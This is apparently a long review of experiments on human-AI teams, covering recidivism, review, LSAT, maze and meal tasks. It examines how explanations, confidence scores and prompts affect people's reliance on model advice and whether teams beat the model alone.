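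- accuracy gain = −*r* × (2*m* − 1)

The ICPSR model was 68.4 percent accurate in distribution and 55.0 percent accurate on the younger defendants. Disagreeing with the model on 10 of every 100 cases lowers people's score relative to the model's by about 3.7 points at the higher accuracy, but by only 1 point at the lower.

Liu and colleagues list exact scores for people with no help, so the formula can be applied to them. In ICPSR, these people scored 7.5 points below the model in-distribution, which corresponds to unskilled disagreement in about 20 percent of cases. At the same rate, they would have scored 2.0 points below the model on younger defendants. The model's decline alone would therefore account for 5.5 points of the 8.4-point change in the gap in ICPSR, and 3.3 points of the 3.9-point change in COMPAS.

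Better selection by people could explain the remainder, about 3 points in ICPSR and half a point in COMPAS. Liu and colleagues caution that a smaller gap need not mean that people behaved differently, so they examined agreement as well as accuracy. The agreement results show that behavior did change in ICPSR, but this narrowed the gap less than the model's own drop in accuracy did.

People may also make poorer use of good advice than of mediocre advice. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. People used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. If the same holds for the recidivism and biography tasks, part of the larger in-distribution gap comes from people failing to defer more when the model is more accurate, in addition to the greater loss of accuracy from each needless override.

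### How the split and the sample were chosen

Liu and colleagues chose the unfamiliar cases to produce a large drop in the model's accuracy, so that they could see whether people reacted to it. In ICPSR they considered dividing defendants by gender, but the model's accuracy differed by only 1 point between the groups. They then tried three ways of dividing by age and kept the one with the largest drop. They used five random seeds to draw the 180 cases of each kind for the experiment, and kept the draw in which the model's scores on the two kinds differed most.

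The last step probably exaggerates the drop. With samples of this size, the difference between the two ICPSR scores typically varies by about 5 points by chance, so the largest of five such differences would overstate the true one by about 6 points on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the in-distribution ICPSR cases they ended up with were easier for the model than the full test set. Those cases were not necessarily easier for people to the same degree, so the selection probably widened the in-distribution gap and narrowed the out-of-distribution one.

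These choices make the estimate of how much the gap narrows less reliable, but they also make it more striking that no team did significantly better than the model. The selection favored unfamiliar cases on which the model did badly, and people alone were about as accurate as the model on the younger defendants.

The sharp dividing line between the groups is another simplification. Liu and colleagues point out that real populations can change gradually, with new cases that partly overlap the old ones. A court, for example, would rarely switch overnight from defendants over 25 to defendants under 25. Because the experiment compares two clearly separated groups, its figures don't estimate the loss to expect when a deployed model slowly goes out of date.

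### Crowdworkers in place of judges

Liu and colleagues accept that crowdworkers are not representative of judges and that judges working with a model might do better. They defend using crowdworkers on the grounds that they beat guessing, their accuracy was close to the model's, and judges find the task hard too. A judge also learns things in court that a seven-line profile leaves out. With that information, a judge could correctly override the model in ways that were impossible in this experiment, but could also override it wrongly by giving too much weight to an impression.

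The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the same concern about the whole field. It argues that heavy use of lay participants and crowdworkers limits what experiments can establish about the people who would use a system, and that low-effort answers can distort measures of reliance. Low effort may have been a problem here too. In the conditions without an interactive display, the median participant took about 7 minutes to complete the instructions, practice examples, 20 test cases and a survey, which leaves less than 20 seconds per case.

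In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalyzed several earlier experiments in which people answered, saw advice and answered again. Two of them allow a comparison between lay people and professionals. In one, 244 non-experts made judgments about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Each experiment had 24 cases, and the advice was wrong in five of them.

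On those five cases, the art participants' accuracy fell from 51.2 percent before the advice to 34.0 percent after it, and the dermatology participants' accuracy fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent. Bad advice lowered the professionals' accuracy less, but they also made less use of good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they corrected themselves about 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the art participants. The tasks were different, so expertise may not be the reason. Still, the results don't justify assuming that judges would be more selective than crowdworkers, because judges might override both good and bad advice more often.

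### When people know that something has changed

The displays in Liu and colleagues' experiment did not show how closely a case resembled the training data. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model when they know that the cases have shifted. They looked at covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes while the relationship between a case's features and the right answer stays the same. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people in that study relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate.

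This is the opposite of what people did in ICPSR, but it resembles the small rise in agreement on short biographies. This may be because people decide how much to rely on a model by how sure they are of their own judgment. An unfamiliar case can make them doubt themselves more than the model, so they rely on it when it is least accurate. Neither experiment establishes this, but it would explain why agreement rose in one task and fell in another when the model became less accurate in both.

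People can also be slow to react when advice gets worse. In a chess experiment that Shaoshan Liu reanalyzed, one group received advice that was right 80 percent of the time for the first 20 problems and 20 percent of the time for the last ten. Only the quality of the advice changed, not the kind of problem. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on problems 11 to 20, then 20.8 percent on the next five and 32.8 percent on the final five. People's answers before they saw the advice showed no comparable decline, so they had not lost the ability to solve the problems.

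These people were about 10 points less accurate than the advice before the change, 1 point more accurate just after it and 13 points more accurate by the end. They gained on the advice only because it worsened more than they did, and their decisions were far worse than before. The small positive gains on the younger ICPSR defendants likewise don't show that people got better at the task, since a team can overtake a failing model without improving.

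Warnings about specific cases have shown more promise than general knowledge of a shift. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had people adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions for cases that either resembled its training data or did not. The best strategy was to make larger adjustments to predictions for the unusual cases, where the algorithm was more likely to err. People who saw both kinds of cases made adjustments that were too similar. Their final predictions were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only one kind.

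Liu and colleagues' participants also saw a mixture, with ten cases of each kind. If people find it hard to switch between intervening a little and intervening a lot, the mixture may have kept them from using anything they noticed about the younger defendants. A group that judged only younger defendants might have done better, but the experiment had no such group.

In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues added a warning when a case's features lay outside the training data, and an endorsement when they lay inside it. Warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35 percent on average, endorsements by 28 percent, and the two together by 49 percent. A third experiment found that the messages also helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data. If errors in the second experiment started at about the same level as in the first, people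 who saw both kinds of case would still make errors roughly 24 to 41 percent larger than people who saw only one kind, even after a 49 percent reduction.

The messages showed people where the algorithm had no similar training examples, without adding any facts about the case. People used this to decide how much to change the algorithm's prediction. Liu and colleagues had proposed this kind of help for defendants and biographies, through a note on how similar each case is to the training set. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues report reductions in distance from the best possible prediction, not from the algorithm's own accuracy, so whether such a note would make a team more accurate than the model in those tasks is untested.

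## Beer reviews and law-school questions: human and model accuracy matched

In the hotel-review experiments, the classifier was about 36 points more accurate than unaided readers, and the models for defendants and biographies were usually more accurate than people too. Bansal and colleagues instead chose three tasks on which their models scored about as well as crowdworkers: beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. On all three, people with the model's advice did better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations to the advice did not increase the gain.

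### Earlier studies of explanations

The earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues collected reported that explanations help human-AI teams, based on the finding that people did better with explained advice than alone. The table adds a loan task and a medical task to the income and house-price results given earlier. The last column, calculated here from the other three, is the share of the gap between people alone and the model alone that the team closed.

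| Task and measure | People alone | Team | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income category, accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Loan defaults, rescaled Brier score | 0 | 0.682 | 1 | 68% |
| Low blood oxygen in surgery, AUC | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 80% |
| House prices, average error | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 | 76% |

The Brier score is based on the squared error of probability forecasts. The scale here runs from 0 for people alone to 1 for the model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the problem gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. The teams closed most of the gap between people alone and the model on every measure, but copying the model would have closed all of it.

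*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation that retells the study, mentions one possible exception. In Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 experiment on book recommendations, the teams probably did do better than either the person or the system alone. But Bilgic and Mooney did not compare explanations with anything simpler, such as the system's confidence in its recommendation, so the explanations may not have been the reason.

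### Why the teams might have fallen short

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the size of the model's lead was partly to blame. A very accurate model leaves little room for improvement, and people who are much less accurate probably miss most of the cases it misses. They also suspected the way the researchers had presented the advice. If a model gives an answer with no measure of its uncertainty, people have little information to help them decide when to doubt it, and they may always follow it or always ignore it.

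The idea that teams will do better when the person and the model are about equally accurate can be called the comparable-accuracy hypothesis. It is plausible because a team that settles disagreements at random scores below its model only when the model is more accurate than the person. If both score 84 percent on a two-answer task, such a team also scores 84 percent, no matter how often it picks the person's answer. Even slight skill in choosing when to override the model would put a team ahead.

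Matching increased the headroom only a little. The review models in this experiment were wrong 16 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the hotel-review classifier. The readers' accuracy differed more, at 82 percent compared with 51 percent. If readers' errors are independent of the model's, the hotel-review readers will be right on 6.6 of the 13 reviews in every 100 that the classifier gets wrong, mostly by luck. The readers in this experiment will be right on about 13 of the 16 that their models get wrong.

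### The tasks, the models and the bonus

In the two review tasks, participants decided whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third task, they answered four-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions test reasoning about short arguments and require no legal knowledge. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a neural network for text, trained separately for each task.

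| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Items the model got right | 42 (84%) | 42 (84%) | 13 (65%) |
| People alone, in a pilot study | 87% | 85% | 67% |

Each condition had about 100 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short screening test. One group worked without the model. The others saw the model's recommended answer and its confidence in that answer, and most also saw an explanation. Explanations therefore had to improve on an answer with a confidence score, which is harder than improving on an answer alone. The review models' raw confidence scores were unreliable, so Bansal and colleagues used separate data to calibrate them better. Participants in the review tasks also learned after each answer whether it was right, so they could learn where the model tended to fail.

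The pay for the reviews discouraged workers from copying the model. Each correct answer earned five cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for finishing above 90 percent or a dollar for finishing above 95. Someone who copied the model on every review would finish at 84 percent and get neither bonus. The LSAT bonuses had lower thresholds of 30, 50 and 85 percent, so someone who copied the model would still have earned the first two.

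### Top-one, top-two and adaptive explanations

A pilot study with 150 workers and a simpler model had tested two ways of explaining an answer, and Bansal and colleagues added another for the main experiment:

- Top-one explanations give the reasons for the model's recommended answer only.
- Top-two explanations also give the reasons for the model's second choice, which on a review is the opposite verdict.
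- Adaptive explanations give reasons for one answer when the model is confident and for two when it is not.

In the pilot, workers who saw reasons for the recommended answer became more likely to accept it even when it was wrong. Showing reasons for both answers weakened this effect, presumably because people considered the alternative, but it was also less helpful when the model was right. To try to combine the advantages, Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive version, which showed the counterargument only when the model was likely to be mistaken.

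For reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by a program called LIME, which fitted a simple model around each prediction to estimate how much each word contributed. Pilot participants had complained that some highlights made no sense, so one of the researchers also picked convincing phrases by hand for a separate adaptive condition. If poor highlights were the problem, the hand-picked phrases should have worked better.

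The LSAT explanations were short written arguments because highlights cannot show a logical connection between sentences. The preparation book supplied an argument for each correct answer, and the researchers wrote arguments for the other answers in the same tone and length. So when the model recommended a wrong answer, people read a carefully written argument for it.

### Teams beat both partners

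On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model alone 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. They therefore corrected the model's wrong answers more often than they overrode its right ones, by 5 reviews per 100. That gain was a little under a third of the 16 points possible.

Teams also achieved complementary performance on book reviews and LSAT questions in every condition. With the confidence score alone, the relative increase in accuracy over unaided people was 2.2 percent on book reviews and 20.1 percent on LSAT questions, compared with about 8.5 percent on beer reviews.

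Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on book reviews to there being few reviews that people found hard and the model got right, which made its advice less useful. Their account of the model's own mistakes is harder to follow. One passage suggests that most people working alone got those reviews right, and another describes the model's errors as much more strongly correlated with people's on books than on the other tasks. Participants also relied on the model least for book reviews. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of book-review participants reported mostly ignoring it, compared with 23 percent for beer and 11 percent for the LSAT. One participant recalled trying the advice for a few rounds and giving up "after I got 2 incorrect answers".

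### No added benefit from explanations

In no task did any kind of explanation make people significantly more accurate than the model's confidence score alone did. On beer reviews, people shown top-one explanations were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people shown only the confidence score. Given the spread of individual scores, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.6 points, so an improvement large enough to matter is unlikely. The hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's highlights.

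A null result overall can hide opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-one explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. The net effect depends on how often each happens. For a model that is right 84 percent of the time:

- change in accuracy = 0.84 × change when the model is right + 0.16 × change when it is wrong

A gain of 1 point when the model is right cancels a loss of 5.25 points when it is wrong. Explanations that merely persuade people should therefore raise the score as long as people are still rejecting a lot of correct advice. This was true of the hotel reviews, where even random highlights helped. The beer-review participants already made few mistakes when the model was right, so persuasion could help little in those cases and could still do harm when the model was wrong. Book reviews were an exception,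 since top-one explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent over the confidence score when the model was wrong.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalyzed both review tasks and reached a similar result in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They estimate that the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and 0 points on beer reviews and between 0 and +1 on book reviews. The only clear effect on beer reviews came from top-two explanations, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 3.

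They also estimated how much the explanations could have helped. They calculated the highest accuracy a perfectly rational agent could reach using the decisions people made without explanations, then repeated the calculation for an agent who also had the explanations. Adding the explanations barely raised this accuracy on either review task, except for top-one explanations of book reviews. People who can already read a beer review learn almost nothing from seeing its strongest words highlighted. In the hotel-review task, where people's own judgments contained little information, the real heatmap and the similar reviews could have helped much more.

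People still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the model's assistance as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The difference was larger on the other two tasks. Faster reading, which accuracy does not measure, may explain part of this preference. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent on beer reviews and 32 percent on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster.

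### How far the confidence score goes

The researchers set the threshold for adaptive explanations at the model's median confidence, about 89 percent, which divided each set of 50 reviews in half. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the threshold and 18 of the 25 below it, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the lower half.

Someone could exploit this without any explanation, by following the model when it is confident and ignoring it otherwise. Suppose that a person is right on 82 percent of beer reviews in either half. The expected score is then:

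- accuracy = 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 82% = 89%

The teams with confidence scores achieved the same result. The match may be a coincidence, since people are probably not equally accurate in the two halves, but it shows that a gain of this size requires no special insight into the model's reasoning. Of the 90 participants whose comments mentioned confidence, 27 percent said they used such a rule, distrusting the model below a cutoff that was usually between 80 and 100 percent.

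The same numbers help explain why adaptive explanations failed to raise accuracy. People who saw both sides of an uncertain case agreed with the model less often, as intended. Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons why this was not enough: people still had to spot the model's high-confidence mistakes, and they had to get the answer right when they rejected an uncertain recommendation. The model made only one confident mistake in 50 reviews, so the first problem could have lowered the review teams' accuracy by at most 2 points. Most of their errors were in the uncertain half, where the counterargument gave people a reason to doubt the model but did not make them much better at judging the review.

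### How the choice of reviews affected the result

The model's 84 percent accuracy reflects how Bansal and colleagues selected the test reviews. They split each review dataset at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, then chose 50 test reviews so that the model would get exactly eight wrong, with four false positives and four false negatives. Neither the paper nor Bansal's dissertation gives the model's accuracy on the full test set.

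The model's accuracy on the full test set was probably higher than 84 percent. The researchers left out a large number of reviews on which the model was more than 99 percent confident, because participants would learn nothing from a display full of near-certain scores. If the adjusted confidence scores were accurate, the model was right about nearly all of the omitted reviews. If those reviews made up half the test set, for example, and the model was right on 84 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 92 percent, and the headroom would be 8 points instead of 16.

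Under the same assumption, the 5-point gain on beer reviews would shrink to 2.5 points on the full set, even if people never overrode the model on the omitted reviews. If they wrongly overrode it on one in twenty of those, the gain would disappear. People would also do better on easy reviews than on hard ones, so the model might not have had much of a lead over people alone on the full set, but the team would still have had fewer of its mistakes to correct.

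Bansal and colleagues also kept only unambiguous reviews, which was reasonable because accuracy means little when the right answer is unclear. But a random test set includes mixed, sarcastic or mislabeled reviews, and when a model gets those wrong, people often cannot correct it. Removing such reviews leaves mistakes that a careful reader has a better chance of catching. People working alone still got 18 percent of the beer reviews wrong, so the sample was not trivially easy.

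The small number of model mistakes is another limit. Every participant in a task saw the same items, so people could improve on the model only on eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. A hundred participants per condition is enough to measure how people handled those 23 mistakes, but we can infer little from that about how they would handle others.

These choices affect the comparison between team and model much more than the comparison between explanations and confidence. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, and participants in every condition judged the same items, so the selection cannot have favored the confidence score by giving that group easier reviews. The objection about ambiguity also applies less to the LSAT result. The researchers checked that the questions were hard to find online and absent from the training data, but they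 describe no filtering for clarity.

### Whether matched accuracy caused the gains

The experiment did not test the comparable-accuracy hypothesis directly, because all three tasks used models of roughly human accuracy. Compared with the hotel-review study, Bansal and colleagues changed the task, showed a confidence score for each answer, gave feedback and paid extra for beating the model. Any of these could have helped. A direct test would vary only the model's accuracy.

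Matched accuracy also does not guarantee that a team will beat the model. On the younger defendants in Liu and colleagues' study, people alone were about as accurate as the model, yet no team beat it by a significant margin. Bansal and colleagues warn of this limit and argue that the overlap in mistakes matters more. A person and a model that each score 84 percent but never fail on the same case could reach 100 percent together if the team always chose the right answer when they disagreed.

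### LSAT questions in 2026

Current models outscore crowdworkers on the LSAT. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on 1,037 questions from older exams and on the official April 2025 exam, which became public after the models' training data ended. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 92 to 100 percent on the official exam and 93 to 99 percent on the older questions. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 official questions correctly.

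Bansal and colleagues used different questions, with four options instead of five, so their scores of 65 percent for the model and 67 percent for people are only roughly comparable with Ku's. The increase in model accuracy is still far larger than the different questions could explain. Three of the models Ku tested each missed only one of 77 official questions, which leaves 1.3 percentage points for a human partner to add, compared with 35 for RoBERTa, the earlier model. If a person who is right 67 percent of the time worked with one of these three models, and their errors were independent, the model would be right in about 97 percent of the disagreements where one of them was right.

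Researchers could still match crowdworkers' accuracy by using a weak model. The two smallest models in the same tests, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored between 53 and 63 percent. Researchers could also recruit stronger people, since the median LSAT score of people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174 out of 180. Such a person might come close to the best models in accuracy, but could improve the model's answer on at most a few questions per exam.

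## Explanation types: static, interactive and checkable

Bansal and colleagues gave people either highlighted words or short written arguments as explanations, and neither raised accuracy more than showing the model's confidence score did. Other researchers have given people displays they can experiment with, explanations that let them check the answer itself, and prompts to think before accepting advice. Explanations that make an answer easy to check have worked best so far, but many tasks don't allow this.

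### What an explanation has to change

For a model that is right in a share *m* of two-answer cases, the formula for accuracy gain can be written in terms of how people treat its advice:

- accuracy gain = (1 − *m*) × share of wrong advice rejected − *m* × share of right advice rejected

An explanation that only persuades people to accept advice lowers the shares of both right and wrong advice they reject. With an accurate model, this narrows the gap between the team and the model, as the random heatmap did for hotel reviews, but a team that rejects nothing only matches the model's score. To score higher, people must become much better at telling wrong advice from right, because right advice is more common. The ICPSR model was right about 68.4 percent of in-distribution cases, so rejecting another 1 percent of its right advice cancels the benefit of rejecting another 2.2 percent of its wrong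 advice.

### Colored features and an editable case

Liu and colleagues compared a static display with an interactive one in the recidivism and biography tasks. The static display colored each of the seven facts about a defendant pink or blue, depending on whether it counted for or against the prediction. In a biography, it colored the ten most heavily weighted words.

The interactive display added a console. In ICPSR, it showed the defendant's actual profile beside a "what-if" copy. People could move sliders for age, prior arrests and prior convictions, or pick a different gender, race, offense type or record of failing to appear in court, and see whether the prediction changed. In BIOS, they could click a word to delete it and click again to restore it. Both consoles also listed the numerical weights. Liu and colleagues built them because psychologists have argued that explaining is a two-way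 process, in which the listener can ask questions.

People who practiced with a display saw cases that an algorithm had chosen to cover the important features. After each case, they saw the correct answer and took a short quiz on which features had pushed the prediction each way. Nobody had a more elaborate display in the test than in practice, so the study used six of the nine possible combinations of practice and test displays. Liu and colleagues included the conditions with practice but no live help because, ideally, people would learn the model's patterns and then outperform it unaided.

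### More useful to people, but no more accurate

The table summarizes the effects of the displays. "Live help" means a display during the test.

| Comparison | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: live help against none | Not significant | Not significant | Higher with live help (significant) |
| Accuracy: interactive against static | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
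| Overtrust: interactive against static | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Live help rated useful: interactive against static | Higher (significant) | Higher (significant) | Not significant |
| Practice rated useful: interactive against static | Not significant | Higher (significant) | Not significant |

The improvement in BIOS extended to the short biographies, except that people with interactive practice and a static display were not significantly more accurate on them than people with no help. The explanations may not have caused any of this improvement, because every live display also showed the model's prediction, and the model was more accurate than unaided people. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

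Liu and colleagues expected the console to help people criticize wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group that had the console in both practice and test showed the highest overtrust of the six groups, although not significantly higher than the group with static displays throughout. The median participant spent 12 minutes on the study in the interactive conditions and 7 in the others, with no measurable gain in accuracy from the extra time.

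Pilot interviews suggest that many people did not know what to do with the console. Some ignored it unless the interviewer prompted them, and others played with it at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

The console may also have drawn participants' attention to the wrong facts. After the recidivism tasks, participants named the three features that had influenced them most. Liu and colleagues compared the answers of everyone who had used a console with those of people who had seen only static displays. All the differences in this table were significant.

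| | Named more often by console users | Named less often by console users | Most strongly correlated with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Age, offense type | Prior convictions | Prior failure to appear, prior arrests, prior convictions |
| COMPAS | Race, sex | Charge degree | Prior crimes, age, race |

Liu and colleagues worry that interactive displays reinforce existing biases about age, race and sex. The evidence is preliminary and comes from what people said about their own decisions, and race was in fact one of the three best predictors in COMPAS. They also suspect that people using the console were worse at choosing when to override the model. In ICPSR, people who had the console during the test were wrong more often when they disagreed with the model than people who had used it only in practice, but the difference was not significant.

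People could use the console to explore how the model behaved, such as whether its prediction would change if the defendant were ten years older, but not to check whether the prediction for the actual defendant was right.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person and a model together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They argue that this accounts for most of the mixed results on explanations. In their view, an explanation need not describe the model's reasoning accurately, and an accurate description doesn't help if it makes the answer no easier to check.

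Fok and Weld's simplest example is a system that says whether a maze has a path to the exit. If the system answers only "yes", a person must solve the maze, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may require searching the whole maze, while checking one takes only as long as following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can be very hard to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once.

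When checking is perfect, even a poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labeling system that is right 10 percent of the time and a person who is right 80 percent of the time. The person accepts every correct label and works out the rest alone:

- team accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

The benefit would be greater on tasks with two possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong reveals the other. A fully checkable explanation of the hotel-review classifier's answers would have let readers score 100 percent.

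A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit proves that it can be reached but not that it is the nearest, so the person still has to examine the others. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A check can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If the drawn path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may still work.

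To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | Tasks | Team beat both person and model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 24 | 3 |

The three exceptions include Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and LSAT questions. In all three, people did as well with the model's answer and confidence alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves, after the results were published. The five successes were also all puzzles or question-answering tasks, which differ from the other tasks in more than how easily people can check an answer.

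### Mazes with a highlighted path

Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes within one task are better evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five of them, with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people alone scored in pilot studies.

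Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that people weigh effort against reward. Someone given a maze and an AI's suggested answer can accept the suggestion without effort, check it, or solve the maze alone. By this reasoning, an explanation should reduce overtrust only if it makes checking the suggestion take much less effort than solving the maze.

In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the suggested exit, and another 170 also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Without a path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The table shows how much the highlighted path reduced overtrust. The estimates are in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the reduction is not established.

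| Maze | Estimated reduction in overtrust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The path clearly helped only on the largest mazes, which were the most laborious to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would also help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, people with the path were also more accurate overall than people with the suggestion alone, although this comparison was exploratory.

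In the second experiment, another 170 people got the same path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"). On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to catch a mistake, but following them square by square took too much work.

In a small exploratory experiment, 15 people saw the path turn blue where it broke through a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This shows that people reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. The design is not practical, however, because a system that can detect where its own path breaks the rules could discard the path and look for another.

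The other two experiments tested the idea that people weigh costs and benefits. When the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, overtrust fell. When people could give up part of their 100 credits of pay for a highlighted path, they gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones. They paid about 19 credits more for highlights than for written directions.

This account fits Bansal and colleagues' results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review may have been so easy that an explanation saved no effort, and that a written argument about an LSAT question may have taken too much effort to follow.

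Mazes, however, are an unusually favorable case because the rules are visible and, in these experiments, a right answer always came with a valid path and a wrong one with an invalid path. Fok and Weld point out that the validity of a real explanation doesn't always match the correctness of the answer. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or reach the right answer for a bad reason. A person who spots the bad reason may then reject correct advice.

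### Defendants, loans and biographies

No display can let people verify a prediction about a defendant in the same way. When the judge decides, the right answer does not yet exist, and it depends partly on events that nobody has recorded, such as whether the defendant loses a job or misses a bus to court. Knowing how the model weighed age and prior arrests does not reduce that uncertainty. At most, an explanation can expose a defect in the model's reasoning, as in Fok and Weld's example of a lung-cancer model that bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. The recidivism displays might likewise have revealed an implausible weight, but the pilot participants often objected to weights that were predictive even though they were counterintuitive.

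Fok and Weld also question whether "overtrust" is the right word for following such a model when it turns out to be wrong. They imagine two loan applicants with identical records for whom a model makes the same prediction. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the model was right for one applicant and wrong for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. They propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the model can be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, some of the overtrust in ICPSR and COMPAS was reasonable, and no explanation could have removed it without also making people reject correct predictions.

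Biographies are easier to check, since the text often makes the profession clear. But the short ones were at most about two or three sentences long, so reading the whole text takes little longer than reading ten colored words in it, and the highlights saved almost no effort. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, this is a reason to expect little benefit from either display.

### Prompts to think first

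One response is to change the person's behavior instead of the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are display features that make people think before relying on advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

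With some designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. With others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs. The table shows how well they found the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Prompts to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
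| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the prompts raised accuracy by about 19 points on that quarter of the meals but, judging from the overall scores, lowered it from about 72 to 67 percent on the rest. With or without prompts, people using the AI scored 18 or 19 points below the AI alone.

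The prompts made people more skeptical of all advice but only slightly better at choosing which advice to reject. They also made the system seem significantly more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such prompts made people more inclined to accept automated advice uncritically.

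### Comparing the options

Another proposal, evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and presents evidence for and against each option. This keeps the person involved in the decision, but Fok and Weld note that it takes more time and effort. It would also give people less opportunity to copy a model that is more accurate than they are.

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's recommendation with the answer the person probably had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. One character was a retired woman of 62 who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. Participants given contrastive explanations read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and then why pilates was better for flexibility. They later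 made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations, and they were no less accurate while they had the advice. This shows a benefit for learning, but not that the person and the model together can beat the model alone while the person is learning.

### Explanations and sources from language models

A large language model usually gives reasons with its answer without being asked. These reasons argue that the answer is correct, and they may not reflect how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people's judgment. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and made half of Theta's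 answers wrong. They used ChatGPT to write the explanations, including persuasive ones for the wrong answers.

Each question had two possible answers, so people's accuracy can be calculated from how often they agreed with Theta's right and wrong answers. The last two columns were calculated for this report. The final column assumes that people would still agree with right and wrong answers at the observed rates if Theta were right 90 percent of the time.

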